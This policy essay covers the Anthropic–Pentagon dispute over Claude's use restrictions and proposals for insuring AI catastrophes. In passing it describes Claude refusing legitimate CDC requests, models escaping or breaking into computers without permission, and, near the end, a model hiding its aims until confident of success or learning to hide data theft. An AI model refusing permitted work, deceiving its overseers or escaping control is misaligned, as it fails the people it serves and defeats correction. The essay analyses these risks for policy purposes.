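Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it couldn't accept Anthropic's limits.

The Pentagon held that the government, acting within the law, should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also said it feared losing the software during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the incident that Michael, the under secretary, gave as a reason. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture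 of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

A military buyer has good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse to work. Some of Anthropic's government customers had already had a milder version of this problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which had safeguards suited to the public rather than to disease researchers. It refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service.

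#### The order and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws meant to keep untrustworthy technology out of government systems. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns.

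#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because each law has its own route for appeals. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25.

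| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Left the other designation in force |

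Lin found that the government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum. Nobody disputed that once the military has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government's conduct also made its fears hard to believe. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Even so, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

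The appeals court in Washington considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant under the broader law. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military can't keep using an old version forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a company that openly enforced limits in its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

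Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeal hearing in May that the government could have ended the contract without any designation, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that officials had to act quickly and that Anthropic might have added new restrictions later.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse predicted that day that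 it would probably take the case, because it has reversed several pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

#### What the dispute means for safety

Anthropic kept its restrictions despite pressure from the Pentagon, but the military found AI with fewer restrictions elsewhere. The Pentagon already had other suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. A companion article in The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests. Vincent reports that the military now uses ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for work it used to do with Claude.

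Anthropic could afford to refuse, and its share sale in November still valued it at $1.5 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in. If Henderson is right about the incentives, other developers may avoid adopting restrictions that a future defence secretary could dislike.

A defence secretary could also use the broad authority that the appeals court described to promote safety, for example by excluding a developer whose poor security made its models easy to tamper with. Whether large government purchases make AI safer therefore depends heavily on what the officials in charge want.

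### Harm to people outside the contract

Anthropic's two restrictions were unusual because they protected people outside the deal, such as Americans whom the military might have watched. Anthropic wanted those terms and the buyer did not. Buyers normally negotiate protections for themselves. CMMC protects the military's information, DORA protects financial services, and an indemnity protects the customer's finances. People outside these contracts generally can't enforce them.

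A single buyer has little financial reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. If an AI catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would cost a bank $50 million, preventing it is worth $50,000 a year to the bank. A proper audit of a frontier developer could cost $1 million or more. Prevention would be worth $50 million a year to a thousand such banks together, enough to pay for many audits, but each bank would prefer the others to pay.

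Large buyers have occasionally acted together to make their suppliers safer. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom were making clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, dozens of brands signed a legally binding agreement on factory safety, and more than 200 eventually joined. They paid for independent engineers to inspect about 1,600 factories and promised to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs. The factories fixed most of the dangers the engineers found.

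The brands were protecting workers they didn't employ, and they went well beyond what Bangladesh was enforcing. But they signed after the collapse, when people had found their labels in the rubble and customers were asking questions. Large AI customers could similarly agree now not to buy from any developer that hasn't passed an independent test for catastrophic risks, but they would have to do it without a disaster to push them.

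## How could losses too large for ordinary insurers be covered and priced?

The main proposals divide very large losses into layers. Ordinary insurers would pay the first few hundred million dollars, AI developers would jointly pay billions more, and investors or the government might pay part of what remained. Whether this also made AI safer would depend on who set the price of coverage and who could inspect the developers.

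| Design | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who sets the price | Who can inspect the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer, up to the limit | The developer, while it has money | The insurer | The insurer |
| Mutual | The mutual, from its members' premiums | The members, through extra contributions | The mutual | The mutual |
| Nuclear model | Private insurers | Every company in the industry, then perhaps the government | Insurers for the first layer, the law for the shared one | Insurers and a public regulator |
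| Terrorism model | Insurers, up to a deductible | The government and insurers together | Insurers, while the government charges nothing in advance | Insurers |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, up to the size of the bond | The developer | Investors, guided by a safety index | The auditors behind the index |

A government could combine these designs. For example, it could require developers to join a mutual, let the mutual sell catastrophe bonds, and promise to pay part of any larger loss.

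### Compulsory insurance

Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance. The weaker one would apply to many companies that build or use AI, require each to carry about $100 million of cover, and let insurers choose what to exclude. Trout expects that several insurers would compete on price, learn about the risk from claims, and exclude catastrophes. Trout also expects the largest developers to meet the requirement through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

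Trout would prefer a law that applied only to the few frontier developers, and only to named catastrophes such as those involving biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. The insurer could not exclude these catastrophes, and cover from captive insurers would not count.

A captive insurer is much like self-insurance, because it pays claims with its parent company's money and no outsider checks the developer's safeguards unless the captive buys reinsurance. If the captive has to hold reserves, though, victims are more likely to receive some compensation. US nuclear rules are more lenient than Trout's proposal, because the Code of Federal Regulations allows a plant's owner to prove that it has "adequate resources" of its own instead of buying a policy.

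A $2 billion policy priced at 8% of its limit would cost $160 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. As with a smaller policy, the price alone would do little to improve safety, because halving a 1% annual chance of a full payout would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $10 million a year. The insurer could still require expensive safeguards if the developer couldn't buy the policy elsewhere.

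Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a large policy, so the law could halt frontier development just because developers couldn't buy the required insurance. Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover through a joint underwriting association if the developers refuse. Such an association pools risks that no single company wants. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and spend less on preventing accidents.

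A compulsory liability policy would still pay only what the developer legally owed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI uses alongside strict liability for some AI harms. Without strict liability, victims of a catastrophe could spend years trying to prove the developer was careless before receiving any of the $2 billion.

### A mutual for AI developers

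In a mutual, developers would insure one another. Each would pay a yearly premium based on its safeguards and the scale of its business, and all would contribute more if a claim used up the premiums. Any surplus would go back to the members. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a promising way to cover AI catastrophes, partly because a mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Its contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't all endorse every claim in it.

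Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss, and they agree to split every loss equally. Each still loses $100 million a year on average, but the most it could lose from one accident falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. If one member then halves its risk, the group's expected losses fall by $50 million a year, but that member keeps only $10 million of the saving and the other four get the rest.

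When members of a mutual insurer share losses equally, each has less reason to be careful itself and more reason to check on the others. The mutual makes its members safer only if it inspects them and charges the riskier ones more.

A mutual owned by AI developers could draw on its members' experts more easily than an outside insurer could, because AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done. But OpenAI would not want a Google engineer to read about its unreleased models. This was less of a problem for power companies, since many sold electricity in different regions and didn't compete directly. An AI mutual would probably need permanent inspectors who could not go back to work for a member for several years after leaving the mutual.

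Rivals that agree on prices and standards may also break antitrust law. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law, but it doesn't protect boycotts. Trout concludes that a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit an AI company. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed in which several states accused insurers of using a boycott to narrow standard liability policies.

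Members could harm a newcomer without excluding it, for example by voting for a testing rule that cost every member $100 million a year, which Google could easily afford but which might put a start-up out of business. Courts might also decide that the exemption doesn't cover an agreement among members to delay releasing their models, although such a delay could do more for safety than any change in premiums. Trout wants the government to make clear that it would not challenge a mutual. Developers would probably want that assurance in a statute if the mutual were to impose conditions like these.

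A mutual with five members would also have very few to share each loss. Shipowners' mutuals insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, so when one ship spills oil, each of the other owners pays very little. If the developers' risks were independent, one of the five would have an accident about once every 20 years, and each of them would pay $2 billion. If a flaw common to all their models caused five accidents at once, each would owe $10 billion, the same as without the mutual.

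### The nuclear model

American nuclear power has the most developed system of layered coverage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site normally carries $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22% of the limit, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers told Trout they might charge for AI catastrophes.

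If a nuclear accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of every large US reactor have to contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this layer as self-insurance by the industry. Owners pay nothing until after an accident, and the law limits how much they owe.

#### Who would pay for a $50 billion accident

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| The site's private insurance | $0.5 billion |
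| Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, at up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| A surcharge on those owners of up to 5% | $0.75 billion |
| No guaranteed source | $33.7 billion |

The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of the private insurance, the shared layer and the surcharge, about $16.3 billion. Congress has committed to deciding whether more relief is needed, but not to paying any particular amount. If it approved no more relief, victims would get about 33 cents for each dollar lost.

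They might also have to wait, because the shared layer would take more than six years to collect in full. An owner can't be charged more than about $24.7 million per reactor in a year for one accident. Insurers can pay smaller claims much faster. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

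A company with one reactor would owe at most $166 million towards the $50 billion, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's. A fairer rule for AI would make the responsible developer pay everything it could before its competitors paid anything. Trout and colleagues discuss a version called shared residual liability. If a developer with $131 billion caused $200 billion of harm, it would pay the $131 billion and the rest of the industry would owe the remaining $69 billion.

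The nuclear scheme also requires owners to guarantee each year that they can pay, for example by showing the regulator a letter of credit or enough expected cash. If an owner still fails to pay, the regulator can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence. AI developers may need stricter rules, because an AI disaster could destroy confidence in all of them at once. Power companies can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at somebody else's plant, but AI developers might lose customers and investors just when their contributions came due. It would be safer to collect some of the money beforehand.

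### Terrorism insurance and a backstop for AI

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Banks often require terrorism insurance before they lend, so its disappearance held up large construction projects.

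Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. According to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026), commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers can decline, and the government pays part of the losses from an attack. Under the version passed in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of policy. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's total losses are large enough. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $5 billion in claims would pay $1.16 billion, and the government would pay $3.84 billion.

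The federal terrorism insurance programme has never paid a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026). But it brought insurers back, and it remains popular in Congress. *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reported on December 8 that the House had passed another extension.

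The programme's weakness is that insurers pay the government nothing in advance, although the Treasury can recover some of its money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The UK's equivalent, Pool Re, charges insurers for its cover. The British government set it up in 1993, after IRA bombings in London had driven reinsurers away.

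The American programme has a cheaper feature that AI policy could copy now. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how, each year, the government requires insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. Trout and colleagues suggest using an attack that involves AI. The estimates would be rough, but insurers would at least have considered the danger beforehand.

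#### Allen's staged proposal

Allen wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI modeled on the one for nuclear accidents, not the one for terrorism. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, and a fund paid for by the industry would then contribute an amount in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only after insurers and developers had paid these amounts. If the fund held $20 billion, a $50 billion disaster would leave the government with $29.5 billion to pay.

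Allen would put this off until a national database of AI incidents showed which losses insurers couldn't cover, because until then Congress would have to guess the right amounts. Waiting makes sense for ordinary failures, but no database will contain enough catastrophes to show how often they happen.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They expect a dedicated market to develop, as it did for cyber risk. Allen replies that if they are right, the government will never have to pay, so the backstop will have cost nothing. But even a backstop that never paid out could have encouraged developers to take more risk, because a guarantee can change what they do long before anyone claims on it.

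### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond would cover losses with investors' money instead of insurers' or taxpayers'. Reti and Weil proposed one for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026). The developer would create a separate company to sell the bond and hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happened, the company would use some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

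Victims could count on this money even if the developer went bankrupt, because the investors would have paid it in beforehand, which is an advantage over the nuclear industry's shared layer.

Investors charge heavily for taking this kind of risk. In Reti and Weil's formula,

coupon = EL + m × EL

where EL is the share of the collateral that investors expect to lose in an average year, and m is a risk multiple. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. They would add an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, which would rate each developer's safeguards. A developer with a worse rating would pay a higher coupon.

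#### What a verified improvement would be worth

Suppose a developer has sold a $500 million bond and auditors then confirm that a new safeguard halves the risk. The table compares the original coupon with two that investors might accept after the audit.

| | Expected loss | Risk multiple | Coupon | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 2% | 5 | 12% | $60 million |
| Afterwards, same multiple | 1% | 5 | 6% | $30 million |
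| Afterwards, higher multiple | 1% | 7 | 8% | $40 million |

If the price stays at the same multiple of the expected loss, the developer saves $30 million a year even though the expected loss falls by only $5 million. But the multiple would probably rise, because investors have to lock up the full $500 million however small the risk is. On existing catastrophe bonds, the multiple tends to be higher when the expected loss is lower. The developer would then save $20 million a year instead. Either amount would pay for a good audit, but not for a safeguard that costs $150 million a year.

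The market for AI catastrophe bonds would be small. Reti and Weil imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only a tenth of a $50 billion disaster. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because investors have to put up all the money in advance and want a high return for it.

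The bonds also wouldn't remove the need for inspections. Hedge funds can compare prices, but they can't test whether a model might escape, so they would rely on the index. Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally refuse because they didn't trust the index or couldn't understand when they would lose their money.

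Investors might also dislike bonds that cover AI disasters because such a disaster would probably make AI shares fall at the same time. A hurricane rarely moves the whole stock market, which is one reason investors buy hurricane bonds. Reti and Weil point out that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

#### How to define an AI disaster

The event that makes investors lose their money is called the trigger. Reti and Weil describe three kinds.

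| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set amount | It reflects what the developer owes | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as a model taking control of more than a set amount of resources | Payment can be fast | The event may not match the harm |
| Losses from AI across the industry pass a set amount | Nobody has to prove whose model was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

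The World Bank's pandemic bonds show that a measurable trigger can work badly. They paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people had died in other countries.

A trigger for loss of control of an AI might require both that a model had broken into computers without its developer's permission and that independent adjusters put the damage above $500 million. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would have met the first condition but almost certainly not the second. Investors would have kept their money, but they might have demanded a higher coupon on OpenAI's next bond.

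Biological attacks would be harder to define, because investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used a model, or which one. The developer would hold much of the evidence. If it admitted that its model had helped, it would release the $500 million, but it might also help victims sue it for billions. An outside body would need access to the developer's records and the power to decide whether the model had helped.

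Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow as soon as a measurable event occurs, and releasing it when a court confirms that the developer is liable. This would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court's ruling.

A government backstop needs an equally clear trigger. Allen points to the drug company Merck, which argued with insurers over whether the NotPetya cyberattack counted as an act of war. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and they settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. He wants Congress to decide in advance which model failures would qualify, how large the losses must be and who would certify them.

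### What could go wrong

#### Subsidised risk

A free backstop would make dangerous development cheaper. Trout replies that developers may already expect a rescue, since no government could credibly promise to do nothing after a catastrophe. An explicit agreement would at least let the government ask for something in return, such as fees, better security or more transparency. The US government has made a modest profit from the fees it charged under Price-Anderson.

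Government coverage works only if the government charges enough for it. For the $29.5 billion layer in Allen's plan, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a full payout each year would justify an annual fee of about $30 million, while a one-in-a-hundred chance would justify $295 million. Officials would have little evidence for choosing between these figures, and developers would lobby for the lower one. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share scores from their classified tests of dangerous abilities, which would also help insurers set prices.

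A government might also want the subsidy. Allen reports that in March 2026 four Chinese agencies issued guidelines to expand insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, aiming to speed up their adoption. He thinks American policy should also help companies adopt AI, but his version would make them pay for the first layers and have their safeguards checked.

#### Liability caps

Insurers like a cap on liability because they then know the most they could lose. But a cap could remove most of a rich developer's incentive to prevent the worst disasters. A safety measure that halves a 1% yearly risk of such a disaster is worth about $655 million a year to a developer that could lose $131 billion, but only $100 million if the law caps its liability at $20 billion.

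Trout accepts that a cap on liability creates some moral hazard but thinks the effect would be small if the cap were high, because beyond some point more liability wouldn't make a company more careful. Nobody knows where that point is for AI, and a $20 billion cap seems too low for a company with several times as much money.

A government can help cover a company's losses without capping its liability. Japan, for example, sets no limit on what a nuclear operator owes after an accident. When Tokyo Electric Power could not pay what it owed after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the government provided financing and took control of the company. Taxpayers still carried much of the risk, but shareholders lost most of their investment first.

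#### Lobbying and regulation

Insurers could make money by lobbying for weaker liability instead of making their customers safer. Trout argues against worrying too much about this, because lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of the insurance industry's influence. Insurers have also lobbied for stricter rules, as they did with airbags. These reasons are less reassuring for a mutual, because the developers would own it and would gain from weaker liability law both as its owners and as potential defendants.

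Governments might also treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to build up their own expertise. Trout considers this concern well founded but argues that compulsory insurance and government expertise can support each other, since companies take private inspectors more seriously when they fear that the government will step in. Nuclear power has both insurers' inspectors and a public regulator that can shut a plant. An insurer that relied on premiums alone could not order a developer to stop a training run, so an insurance law should not remove anyone else's power to do so.

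#### Small companies

A $160 million premium would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue but nearly a third of the revenue of a $500 million-a-year company. Trout would apply the requirement only to frontier developers, and suggests that smaller ones could buy less cover if the law ever reached them. Barring captive insurers would also help smaller companies, because Google would have to buy cover in the same market as they do. But a small company can cause a very large disaster if its model is capable enough, so a law that exempted companies with low revenue would miss some of the risk.

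### Losses that nobody can insure

Neither insurers nor investors in catastrophe bonds have a financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a payout. If a developer's models had a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident and a 1% chance of killing everyone, a fair premium would reflect only the risk of the accident.

Insurers also put no price on some smaller harms, because nobody can bring a claim for them. Trout's example is the slow decline of American newsrooms, which social media algorithms may have helped cause. Many people each lost a little, most hardly noticed, and no court could determine how much each company owed them. AI could do similar damage by making people less able to tell what is true, and no insurer would pay for it.

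Reti and Weil argue that their bonds would still make extinction less likely, because the safety standards needed for a lower coupon would also help prevent the worst disasters. This is plausible when smaller accidents and the worst disasters have the same cause. A model that escapes from a test might steal some money or cause far greater harm, depending on how capable it is. Better containment would help prevent both, and the risk of the smaller accident would give an insurer reason to require it.

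An insurer covering the whole loss from an AI accident would still want too little containment. Suppose stronger containment costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The insurer would save $10 million a year on average, so it would not pay for the containment, even if it also made extinction less likely.

The argument fails completely when the worst disaster has no smaller version. A model that was hiding its aims might behave perfectly until it was confident of success, so its developer would have an excellent claims record and a low premium. A developer might also prevent only the small accidents, as it might under Weil's punitive damages. For example, if it trained a model not to be caught stealing data, the model might learn to hide the theft.

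The designs also depend on a government that can make the developer take part. The United States could refuse to let an uninsured foreign company sell its models there, much as ports turn away uninsured tankers. It could do little about a company that sold only in other countries, even if an accident there harmed Americans.

Openly released models are even harder to insure. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. An insurer could inspect the model before release and charge a single large premium, but it could not count the users afterwards or see what they were doing. If it later found a serious flaw and cancelled the policy, people could keep using their copies.
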